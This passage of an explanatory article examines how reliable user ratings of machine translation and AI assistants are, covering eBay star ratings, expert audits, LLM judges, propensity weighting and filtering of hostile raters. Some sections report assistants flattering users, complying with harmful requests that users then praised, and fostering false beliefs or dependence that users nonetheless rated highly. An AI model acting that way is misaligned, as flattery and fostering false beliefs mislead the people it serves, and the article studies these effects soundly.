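| The purchase, such as a late delivery | Compare ratings from people who have bought the item with ratings from people who haven't |
| Missing instructions | Show a short definition of the stars to a random half of users |
| Malice or accidental clicks | See whether other users rate the same title similarly, and whether some users give everything one star |
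| Attention to fluency rather than accuracy | Have experts rate fluency and accuracy separately, then compare each with the users' stars |

eBay's existing data could have helped with malice and accidents. Shoppers had rated 34% of the titles more than once. That is about 23,600 titles with an average of roughly four ratings each, enough to measure whether shoppers agreed with each other. If several people independently gave a title one star, a malicious or careless user would be an unlikely explanation, and the cause would probably be something they all saw, such as the translation or the photograph. If their ratings of the same title were scattered, collecting more ratings per title would help.

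Kreutzer and colleagues say that the shoppers' ratings varied a lot, but give no figure for agreement among the shoppers. They measured the reliability of the experts' ratings, then used those ratings to check the validity of the shoppers' ratings. Their conclusion that the shoppers' ratings are unreliable is therefore less direct than it sounds. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, describes unreliable judgements only as the conjectured reason for the disappointing results of training on the ratings.

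Missing instructions can explain only part of the disagreement. If shoppers were simply stricter or more lenient than the experts, their ratings would still correlate with the experts' ratings. The correlation would disappear only if shoppers shared a different idea of what makes a translation good, or if each had their own.

Fluency could be part of that different idea. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites evidence that errors in fluency damage people's trust in machine translation more than errors in meaning do, and that people use fluency to judge a translation's overall quality. eBay's experts had instructions to do nearly the opposite. A shopper who gave two stars to an accurate title in clumsy Spanish would look wrong to an expert who had to give it four.

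### When consistent ratings measure the wrong thing

Influences other than translation quality, such as the product itself, can be hard to notice because they may make ratings more consistent. If everyone dislikes a lamp, they may all give its title one star.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports a case in which consistent ratings did not measure what researchers wanted. Sixteen systems had each summarised the same 100 news articles, and three experts and five crowdworkers had rated all 1,600 summaries. Both groups were consistent. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. But the correlation between the two groups' averages was only 0.01 to 0.07 on the four qualities they rated.

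The article being summarized accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores. The system that wrote the summary accounted for about 1%, no more than would be expected by chance. In the experts' scores, the system accounted for 18% to 34%. The crowdworkers' scores therefore reflected something consistently, but they could not be used to choose the best system.

Companies can make the same calculation with user ratings, without paying experts. If translations of phone cases get higher ratings than translations of car parts, but old and new versions of the translation system get the same ratings, the ratings may depend more on the products than on the translations. This is only a warning sign, because the two versions may be equally good. Narayanan's results also don't prove that the experts were right. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first ratings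 in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once, alone.

### Checking the experts

An audit depends on careful experts, and knowing two languages doesn't by itself make someone careful. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did, possibly because they missed subtle problems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators marked individual errors in translations from an international competition. Crowdworkers' scores correlated weakly with the professionals' assessments and ranked the systems quite differently. Several automatic scores agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowdworkers did.

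Time pressure on evaluators matters too. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 professional translators to assess English-to-Russian translations without time pressure. They compared the results with the competition's annotations and with those by evaluators at the technology company Yandex, who spoke good English but did not need a degree or experience in translation.

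| Annotators | Median time per passage | Errors found per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Competition annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Yandex evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The Yandex evaluators used the same method as the competition annotators, so the two groups' results differed because of the people and the time they took. Finding more errors does not prove that all of them are real. But the Yandex evaluators' overall scores also separated the eight translations of each text, seven by machines and one by a human, into seven groups of clearly different quality, while the competition's scores for the same passages separated them into only two. In an audit, hurried experts could miss the faults that users complain about and then conclude that the users are wrong.

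Better experts cost more. Having three experts each rate 1,000 outputs would take about 28 hours at the competition's speed and 315 hours at the professionals'. Product titles should take less time because they are shorter than the passages in that study. With a fixed budget, it makes sense to have careful experts rate fewer outputs, since their ratings will contain less noise. With 300 outputs, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is still only about 0.11.

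When experts disagree as much as eBay's did, a company should improve the experts' task before drawing conclusions about its users. It can ask for separate accuracy and fluency scores, as Popov and colleagues did, and discuss examples with the experts before they start. It can also pay to have the experts' work reviewed. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) provides evidence that annotations of translation errors improve when a professional translator reviews them, whether they came from the same translator, a colleague or an automatic system.

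### The dispute over written feedback

Automatic judges are much cheaper than experts, and many researchers now use one language model to evaluate another's answers. This has led to a dispute about the feedback that users write in chats, such as "No, I said Tuesday" or a request rephrased because the first answer missed the point. Researchers disagree about whether this feedback is too noisy to be useful or whether automatic judges fail to detect its value.

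Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took conversations in which a user had responded negatively to a chatbot's answer. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two new answers, one given only the original request and the other given the user's feedback as well. A reward model then compared the two. On conversations from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection, the answer written with feedback won only 48% of the time when the reward model's input included the feedback, and 19% of the time when it did not.

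They also trained two small models on the new answers. Training on answers written with feedback gave better results than training on answers written from scratch in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions. It gave worse results in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions. Positive feedback was also a problem, because some users praised chatbots for complying with harmful requests.

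Some of this noise may come from the method rather than the users. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find feedback in the conversations. When they tested it on conversations they had labelled by hand, it missed about 64% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is at fault. They took 1,000 examples of negative feedback from real conversations and had two models revise the answers, with and without seeing the feedback. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision had fixed the user's complaint. With feedback, the share of complaints fixed rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one, Qwen3-8B.

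Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked the same judge which of the two revisions was better overall. In cases where the judge had earlier found that only the revision written with feedback fixed the problem, it chose that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. They think style influenced the judge's choices, because revisions written without feedback more often changed the tone or formatting without changing the content.

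The judge's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem are the weak point. On 63 revisions from real conversations, the kappa between its verdicts and a human annotator's was only 0.24. Raw agreement may have been higher than this suggests. If both considered 80% of the revisions fixed, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agreed on about 76% of them. Even so, the improvement from feedback and the judge's apparent mistakes both depend on these uncertain verdicts. Human annotators also could not check the judge's choices between revisions, because the long answers on many different subjects proved too hard to compare.

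The evidence from artificial errors is stronger. The researchers had a model plant mistakes in good answers to coding, mathematics and logic questions, for example by replacing the name of one software library with another. Knowing the mistake made it much easier to tell whether a revision had fixed it, and the judge and the human annotator agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Feedback again helped both models. When only the larger model's revision with feedback had fixed the mistake, the judge preferred it just 55% of the time.

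The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured whether feedback helps to fix the answer that a user complained about. Liu and colleagues measured whether the new answer is better overall, and whether training on such answers helps with other people's questions. Feedback can help to fix the problem a user complained about without making the answer better overall or helping with other people's questions. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that feedback is useful for their request, but the next person who asks for a pasta recipe may not want a vegan one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a filter to remove this kind of feedback, and it kept only 48% of the examples.

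A company that uses an AI judge to audit its ratings should therefore ask it about specific faults, such as whether a translation leaves out part of the original, rather than ask which output is better. It should also compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. A more capable judge will not necessarily agree more with users. Narayanan tested judges of six sizes on the news summaries, and the largest correlated much more strongly with the experts than the smallest did (0.55 compared with 0.13), but the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed close to zero at every size.

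Results for written feedback also don't apply directly to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which give much less information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by giving the models less information about the planted mistakes. The table shows the share of mistakes each model fixed.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
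| What is wrong with it | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

"The answer is wrong" is the closest equivalent to a thumbs-down, and it helped by about 3 and 10 percentage points. A real thumbs-down would probably help less, because users sometimes click it on correct answers, and every answer in this test contained a mistake.

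## Correcting for who rates, when and why

Ratings can mislead even if every one is accurate, because users leave most outputs unrated. If users are more likely to rate bad answers than good ones, the assistant will look worse than it is, and a change in users' rating habits will look like a change in the assistant. Companies can correct for this only with information that the volunteered ratings don't contain.

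### Who rates what

Missing ratings cause bias if users' decision to rate depends on their opinion of the output, a case statisticians call "missing not at random". They do little harm if users skip the rating for unrelated reasons, such as being in a hurry.

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) looked for this problem on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, where listeners could give songs one to five stars. In 2006 they asked 5,400 volunteers to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. They compared these ratings with those the same listeners had already given to songs they had chosen to rate. High ratings were many times rarer among the random songs.

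The difference came from which songs people rated, not from listeners judging more harshly for the study. In about 1,700 cases someone had rated the same song both for the study and outside it, and the two ratings mostly agreed. When asked how often they rate a song they love, 94% answered "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about.

LaunchCast also played more of what its listeners liked, so they had fewer chances to rate songs they disliked. Online shops have a similar combination of problems. Their reviews often form a J shape, with many five-star ratings, some one-star ratings and few in between. In *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang attribute this to two biases. People mostly buy what they expect to like, and buyers with moderate opinions tend not to write reviews. When they had everyone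 in an experiment review the same music CD, the ratings formed a single peak, with a lower average than on Amazon.

Both biases can affect translation services and assistants. Someone who finds an assistant poor at legal questions will stop asking them, so the remaining ratings of legal answers come from happier users. Someone who gets an adequate answer usually reads it without rating it. Users' choice of what to ask tends to raise ratings, but their choice of what to rate can raise or lower them, depending on whether delight or annoyance is the stronger motive for rating. A company therefore can't assume that its volunteered ratings are too high just because shop reviews are.

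### Inverse propensity weighting

Companies rarely publish how often users rate good and bad answers, so the following figures are invented. An assistant gives 100,000 answers, 80% of them good. Users rate 0.5% of the good answers, always with a thumbs-up, and 3% of the bad ones, always with a thumbs-down.

| | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Response propensity | 0.5% | 3% |
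| Ratings received | 400 thumbs-up | 600 thumbs-down |
| Weight of each rating | 1 / 0.005 = 200 | 1 / 0.03 = 33.3 |
| Weighted total | 80,000 | 20,000 |

Only 40% of the 1,000 ratings are positive. But each thumbs-up represents 200 good answers, whereas each thumbs-down represents about 33 bad ones. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its response propensity restores the true share of 80%. In general, the estimate is

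$$\hat q=\frac{\sum_{i} y_i/p_i}{\sum_{i} 1/p_i}$$

where the sums run over the rated answers, *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the propensity of that rating. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, describe this version and another that divides by the number of answers shown instead of the sum of the weights. Dividing by the number shown gives an unbiased estimate. Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a small bias but often makes the estimate more stable.

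Schnabel and colleagues also show how badly unweighted ratings can mislead. They took film ratings from MovieLens and filled in the missing ones with estimates to get a complete set of "true" ratings. They then hid 95% of the ratings, mostly low ones, to imitate viewers who rarely rate films they dislike. One set of predictions had fives in place of some one-star ratings. Another had fives in place of the same number of four-star ratings, which is a much smaller error.

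| Average error, in stars | True value | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-star ratings predicted as five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star ratings predicted as five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted estimate ranks the worse predictions first, because the films they get wrong are ones that hardly anybody rated.

Weighting can let a few ratings dominate the result. At a propensity of 0.1%, about the rate at which users of one assistant gave Love reactions, one click counts as 1,000 answers. Engineers can cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias.

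Errors in the propensities also bias the estimate. If the company knows the propensities exactly, the 1,000 ratings above give a margin of error of about two percentage points. But if it believes that users rate 3% of bad answers when they really rate 2%, it will estimate that 80% of answers are good when the true figure is 73%. Even with perfect weights, the company can estimate only the ratings that silent users would have given, so it will still miss mistranslations that users can't spot.

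### How a friendlier version can seem better

Suppose the company releases a version that ends its answers more warmly, and users now give a thumbs-up to 0.8% of good answers instead of 0.5%. The quality of the answers hasn't changed, and users still give a thumbs-down to 3% of the bad ones. The company receives 640 thumbs-ups and 600 thumbs-downs, so the positive share rises from 40% to 52%.

An increase of this size is more than five times its standard error, so it would be highly significant by the usual statistical test. An A/B test would not remove the problem. Assigning users at random makes the two groups comparable, but the friendlier version still changes how readily its users rate.

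The effect is easier to see with odds, meaning the number of positive cases for each negative one:

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}}=\frac{\text{good answers}}{\text{bad answers}}\times\frac{p_{\text{good}}}{p_{\text{bad}}}$$

The old version gave four good answers for each bad one, but dissatisfied users were six times as likely to rate as satisfied users, so it received two thumbs-ups for every three thumbs-downs. If this ratio between the two groups' propensities to rate is the same for two versions, the one with the higher positive share is better, even though both shares are wrong as estimates of how many answers were good. The comparison remains valid if, for example, a more visible button doubles both propensities. It fails when a change affects the propensities of satisfied and dissatisfied users by different factors.

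A change in how often users rate good and bad answers can also hide a decline in quality. If users rated as they did with the friendlier version, the share of good answers could drop from 80% to about 71% before the share of positive ratings fell back to 40%.

The company has to estimate the propensities again whenever it changes the assistant's tone, the rating buttons or anything else that might affect people's willingness to rate. If it applied the old weights of 200 and 33.3 to the friendlier version, it would wrongly conclude that 86% of the answers were good.

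### Why the ratings alone are not enough

The company in the example doesn't know that 80% of its answers are good. Its records show 400 thumbs-ups, 600 thumbs-downs and 99,000 unrated answers. Many combinations of quality and propensity would produce exactly those numbers:

| True share of good answers | Propensity for good answers | Propensity for bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.42% | 12% |
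| 80% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 40% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 2% | 0.75% |

Collecting ten times as many volunteered ratings would not help, because every row would still fit them equally well. The formula that Schnabel and colleagues use to estimate propensities shows what is missing:

$$P(\text{rated}\mid\text{good})=\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{rated})\times P(\text{rated})}{P(\text{good})}$$

The company can count both terms in the numerator, which are the share of ratings that are positive (40%) and the share of all answers that users rated (1%). It can estimate the denominator, the share of all answers that are good, only from a random sample. If 80% of the sampled answers are good, the propensity for good answers (the chance that a good answer gets rated) is 0.40 × 0.01 / 0.80, or 0.5%.

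Weights are useful even to a company that already knows its overall approval rate from a random sample, because that sample is usually small. A thousand randomly sampled ratings may cover only a handful of Catalan translations, while the volunteered ratings cover hundreds. The company can weight those hundreds to estimate the quality of Catalan translations, provided that Catalan speakers have similar rating habits to everyone else. It can also use the weights in training, so that the system doesn't learn mostly from the kinds of answer that annoy people enough to rate them.

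A small random sample of ratings can greatly improve training. Schnabel and colleagues trained a song recommender on more than 300,000 ratings that Yahoo listeners had volunteered, and used about 2,700 ratings of randomly chosen songs to estimate the propensities. Weighting the training ratings with these propensities reduced the average error on other random songs from 1.15 stars to 0.81. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes more recent methods that also use a few random ratings, in their case to adjust propensities estimated from a large biased set.

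Engineers can estimate propensities without a random sample by training a model to predict who will rate from observable features such as the user's device, language and topic. In a test with shoppers rating coats, this reduced the average error from 0.92 to 0.86 stars. The method assumes that two people with the same device, language and topic are equally likely to rate an answer, regardless of whether they liked it. That is a poor assumption for thumbs, since many people click them because they liked or disliked something.

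### Asking at random and following up

The simplest way to get a random sample is for the app to request ratings on outputs it picks at random. The requests should also appear at random points in a conversation, because users who give up partway would never see a request that comes only at the end.

Many people dislike frequent requests for ratings, so a company may want to request only one a month from each user. Each answer then has a one in 100 chance of being selected for a request if the user asks 100 questions a month, and a one in ten chance if the user asks ten. The company knows these probabilities exactly because it set them. To describe the average answer, it should give the heavy user's rating ten times the weight of the light user's.

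A system that asks users for ratings doesn't control who replies. Suppose it requests ratings for 1,000 answers, of which 800 are good and 200 bad. Users reply for 20% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones, which gives 160 thumbs-ups and 60 thumbs-downs. The positive share is 73%, below the true 80% but far closer to it than the 40% among volunteered ratings, because a direct request narrows the gap between how often users rate good and bad answers.

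The company can correct the rest by following up with a random 100 of the 780 people who didn't reply. It could, for example, ask them again at their next visit or offer a small payment. If all 100 answer, about 82 will be positive. Each reply represents 7.8 of the 780, so the company estimates that about 640 of them were satisfied. Adding the original 160 gives 800 out of 1,000, which is the true number.

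Some people will ignore the second request too. The company can't tell how they differ from those who answer, but it can calculate how much they could change the result. Before any follow-up, the true share of happy users could have been between 16%, if all 780 silent users were unhappy, and 94%, if all were happy. If 80 of the 100 people answer the follow-up and about 66 of those are positive, the possible range for the whole sample narrows to between 67% and 83%, ignoring sampling error.

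Experts can also judge the outputs that users didn't rate. This avoids missing ratings, since a company can require its experts to rate everything. But it replaces the users' opinions with the experts', and eBay's audit found no relationship between the two. Expert judgements work best for checking whether unrated outputs are much better or worse than rated ones.

### Asking at the right time

Even if every user replies, a rating may depend on when the company asks for it. Right after reading an answer, a user knows how pleasant and quick the exchange was, but may not yet know whether the advice worked.

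In a Microsoft Research study, *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 American workers to write two short professional documents with an AI assistant: a proposal about a four-day week for city employees and a plan for introducing hybrid work at a client company. For the first document, about half used an ordinary chat window. The others used an assistant that first asked them to specify their readers, message and goals, then offered choices about the analysis and structure. Everyone used the ordinary chat window for the second document.

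People who had used the planning questions wrote better documents. A language model scored their documents 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, a small but statistically significant difference. Human raters, who assessed 107 of the documents, scored them 0.44 points higher. Most of the benefit remained in the second document, when the questions were no longer available. Three days later, 65% of the people who had used the questions could recall the topic of their first document, compared with 46% of the others.

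Yet immediately after the first document, they rated the assistant's helpfulness 0.34 points lower on a five-point scale and felt less in control. A company that used these ratings to choose between the two assistants would have chosen the one that led to worse writing.

Inverse propensity weighting could not have corrected this, because nearly everyone answered the question. The participants had spent an average of 28 minutes on the first document, compared with 16 minutes in the other group, and had found the work more demanding. They had experienced the extra effort of the planning questions, but they had no other document to compare theirs with, and their later work had not yet benefited.

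Their ratings weren't necessarily mistaken, though. Eleven extra minutes is a long time for a small improvement, and a busy worker could reasonably call the faster assistant more helpful. The study shows that people can rate an assistant as more helpful even when their work with it is worse. It doesn't show that they would have changed their minds later, because Kewenig and colleagues asked about helpfulness only once.

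A company can test how timing affects ratings by asking a random half of its users straight away and the other half a day or a week later. The delay should suit the task. A programmer may know by the next morning whether some code works, while a shopper has to wait for the parcel to learn whether a translated title described the product correctly.

But later requests get fewer replies. Only about half of the participants in the Microsoft experiment completed the survey after three days, despite a chance to win an extra £30. The experiment's two groups dropped out at almost the same rate, and 26 characteristics taken together didn't predict who would return. The people who didn't return may still have differed in ways nobody measured. A company that delays its requests may therefore need more follow-up to avoid introducing selection bias.

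Measuring the results directly is another option, but it takes large samples. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their writing after feedback from assistants that ranged from objective to strongly flattering. Their writing improved by 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 5 with the objective assistant and by 0.24 with the most flattering one. The difference in final quality was not significant, which could mean that flattery did no harm or that the effect was too small for the study to detect.

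### Approval of advice that people may regret

In the Microsoft experiment, people gave lower ratings to an assistant that made them work harder. Ratings can also favour an assistant that does too much of someone's thinking. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that users would come to believe something false, let the assistant make moral judgements for them, or hand over personal decisions and actions. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of messages to a romantic partner and appeared to send them unchanged.

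Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million ordinary conversations the researchers analysed. To see how users rated risky conversations, they used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, from late 2024 to late 2025. A language model classified each one. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

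Approval depended on whether users had recognised the harm. The share of positive ratings was well below average in conversations with signs that the user had already acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message written by the assistant and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". But the share was above average where users had apparently come to believe something false. Asking for ratings later could therefore catch messages that users regret, but not false beliefs they still hold.

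These figures don't prove that users prefer harmful answers. The users didn't see a safer answer for comparison, and each rating applied to a whole conversation rather than a single answer. Users also chose whether to rate. If satisfied users are especially likely to click thumbs-up after an emotional conversation, the share of positive ratings will be high even if the average user in such conversations is no happier than anyone else. The pattern appeared in every subject area the researchers checked, so differences between subjects such as relationship advice and programming don't fully explain it.

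The share of rated conversations with these risks rose during the period, particularly from around June 2025, and a change in who rates could also explain part of that rise. Sharma, McCain and colleagues point out that as assistants make fewer basic mistakes, people will complain less about them, so other conversations will make up more of the feedback. For example, if 50 of 1,000 ratings concern risky conversations, and better programming answers then prevent 300 of the other ratings, the risky share rises from 5% to about 7% with no change in the number of risky conversations. Regularly taking a random sample of all conversations would show whether risky ones have actually become more common.

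The researchers also tested whether a reward model would encourage such answers. They used one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, and had it choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. The chosen answers were about as likely to carry these risks as answers picked at random. That is better than the thumbs data might suggest, but it also means the reward model offered little protection against them.

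### Careless and hostile raters

Random clicks mostly make ratings less informative. If a tenth of all ratings are accidental and equally likely to be thumbs up or down, a positive share of 40% becomes 41% and one of 52% stays almost the same. The difference between the versions shrinks by a tenth, so the company needs more ratings to detect it. Hostile users are more dangerous because their false ratings all shift the result in the same direction.

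Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested several ways to filter out such users, whom they call trolls. Their data were messages that people had labelled as safe or unsafe, so the results apply only indirectly to ratings of an assistant's answers. They simulated users with about ten messages each, made half of the users trolls, and trained a classifier on 200 of the messages. The classifier got 4% of new messages wrong when all users were honest, and 31% wrong when the trolls reversed 80% of their labels.

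To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the data into several parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. They could then remove the labels that disagreed with the predictions, all labels from users with too many disagreements, or both. The table shows the classifier's error rate after each kind of filtering.

| Filtering | Trolls reverse most labels | Trolls label at random | Trolls mark everything "safe" | Trolls send only disguised unsafe messages, marked "safe" |
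|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Both | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of trolls | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Removing both worked best in most cases. Banning users was less effective by itself because it discarded correct labels from part-time trolls and missed bad labels from users just below the limit.

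A softer method scores each label partly by its own plausibility and partly by the average plausibility of the user's other labels. Suppose the model gives a label a 60% chance of being right. If the same user's other labels average 90%, and both parts count equally, the score is 75%, and the label stays. If they average 20%, the score is 40%, and the company might remove it. This method reduced the error rate to 15% when trolls reversed their labels. Unlike the other filters that used information about users, it did no damage when everyone was honest.

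Every method that removed data failed against trolls who sent only disguised unsafe messages and marked them as safe. The model had no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so it tended to treat the trolls as reliable and the honest users as unreliable. To recognise an attack like this, a company needs some labels from people it trusts.

Ju and colleagues also used conversations with Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers considered 31% of the human messages poor, and 42% of the poor ones rude or inappropriate. On a sample of 527 messages, the softer method identified poor messages better than a method applied to each message separately. This supports the idea that troublemakers tend to misbehave repeatedly, but the test concerned what people wrote to the chatbot, not how they rated it.

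Filtering ratings is harder than filtering safety labels because people can honestly disagree about an answer. Even in the simulation with label-reversing trolls, 46% of the messages that the combined filter removed were false alarms. With ratings, the false alarms could include most of the users from a minority group. A Mexican shopper who dislikes translations written in the Spanish of Spain may disagree with most other raters and still be right about what Mexican shoppers want. Before excluding users, a company should look at a sample of their ratings and check whether the users share a language, region or kind of task. Filtering raters by consistency wouldn't catch a determined troll, who can give the same false rating every time.

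Limits per account are simpler and don't require the company to decide who is honest. In the example with 400 thumbs-ups and 600 thumbs-downs, one account that added 200 thumbs-ups would raise the positive share from 40% to 50%. If the company counted at most five ratings per account, the share would barely change. It should choose the five at random from the account's ratings, since the first five might all come from one bad morning. A single user's votes can alter a model trained on them, so the company should apply the limit to training data as well as to its statistics.

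People can open many accounts, so the company may also give less weight to ratings from new accounts and look for groups of accounts that rate the same outputs within minutes of each other. It should accept ratings only for outputs it showed to the account rating them, which it can check from the output number. Ratings given in response to random requests are harder to manipulate than volunteered ones, because a hostile user can't choose when a request will appear. If the volunteered ratings suddenly change and the requested ones don't, the company should investigate before training on the volunteered ratings.

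## Running a rating experiment that gives more dependable answers

Companies can avoid many of the problems with volunteered ratings by recruiting raters and choosing what each one rates. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler describe such an experiment, which followed disappointing results with eBay shoppers' star ratings. They tested whether people judge translations more consistently by rating one at a time on a five-point scale or by choosing the better of two.

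### The 2018 experiment, step by step

1. Produce two translations of each sentence. The researchers translated German sentences from TED talks into English with a general system and with one adapted to TED talks. They discarded sentences for which both systems gave the same translation.
2. Pick pairs that differ in quality but not in length. The researchers chose 400 pairs with a large difference in an automatic score and a small difference in length, so that raters couldn't simply favour the longer translation.
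3. Turn the pairs into two tasks. In one, people rate all 800 translations separately, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". In the other, they see each pair and choose a translation or "no preference".
4. Repeat some items to test each rater against themselves. The researchers repeated 100 random pairs, which made 1,000 translations to rate in the first task and 500 pairs to judge in the second.
5. Shuffle everything into five blocks, with no item appearing twice in the same block.
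6. Give the tasks to people who know both languages. Sixteen university students rated single translations and 14 others judged pairs. They saw the German original but no reference translation, because users of a translation service don't have one either.

The raters received no definition of a good translation, so like eBay's shoppers, they had to decide for themselves how much a missing phrase mattered compared with clumsy wording. But they could all read the original, and they had no product or late delivery to be annoyed about.

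An item at the end of one block could reappear at the start of the next, so some raters may have remembered their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Leaving several days between showings is safer.

### Krippendorff's alpha

To measure agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same translation, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement expected if the ratings were unrelated to the translations. As with Fleiss' kappa, a value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

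For five-point ratings, alpha measures disagreement as the average squared difference between two ratings. Unlike kappa, it therefore treats a one and a five as 16 times as much disagreement as a four and a five. Alpha also works when some raters have skipped some items, which makes it practical for a live product.

In the following invented example, a strict and a lenient rater judge the same five translations.

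| Translation | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Strict, standardised | Lenient, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | -1 | -1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | -1 | -1 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The two raters are always two stars apart, so the observed disagreement is 2², or 4. The average squared difference across all pairs of the ten ratings is also 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/4 = 0, even though the raters agree completely about which translations are better.

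Standardising removes the difference in strictness. It subtracts each rater's own average from their ratings and divides the result by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread their ratings:

$$z=\frac{\text{rating}-\text{rater's average}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

The strict rater's average is 2 and the lenient rater's is 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Their standardised ratings are identical, so alpha rises to 1.

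### How much the raters agreed

Standardising helped the real raters much less than the invented ones.

| Ratings | Agreement between raters | Raters' agreement with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five points, standardised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Five points, standardised, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Five points, standardised, most disputed items removed | 0.32 | 0.38 |
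| Pairs | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Pairs, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pairs, most disputed items removed | 0.35 | 0.57 |

People agreed with each other about equally in both tasks. They agreed with themselves more when they compared pairs. That difference was not significant (*p* = 0.16), but with only 30 people the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

The researchers found a significant improvement from standardising. However, their test probably overstates the certainty of this result, because it treated 331 comparisons between raters as independent when they came from only 30 people.

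Raters found choosing between pairs slightly easier than rating single translations on a five-point scale. They scored the tasks 5.7 and 4.8 respectively, where 1 was very difficult and 10 very easy. When rating single translations, they struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other, or to score a long sentence with one serious mistake. Pairs were hard to judge when both translations were similar or equally bad. Everyone preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities", but raters split over a sentence about composers in which both systems had turned the name Esa-Pekka Salonen into "esa-pekka salons".

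A rater who cares most about accuracy and one who cares most about fluency may each choose consistently and still disagree on such pairs. This could explain why raters agreed with themselves more than with each other. Standardising can't correct for this, because choices between two translations don't produce an average score for each rater that could be subtracted.

### The costs of standardising and filtering

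Standardising each person's ratings requires several of them, and most customers never give that many. A single rating has no standard deviation, and two different ratings always become -0.71 and 0.71, whether the customer gave one and five stars or four and five.

Raters also need to have judged similar material. In the 2018 experiment, everyone in a group had the same items, so a low average meant a strict rater. A customer who mostly translates legal contracts may have a low average because the translations are worse, and standardising would hide this. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) suggests that differences between professional raters may also come partly from the passages they received.

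Standardising also cannot create agreement about quality. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated outputs from eight systems, and their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Alpha was only 0.014. The correlation between any two annotators, which ignores differences in strictness, was about 0.17. Standardising would raise alpha to roughly that correlation, which is still low. The annotators also favoured different systems, and the overall differences between systems were not significant once the analysis allowed for this.

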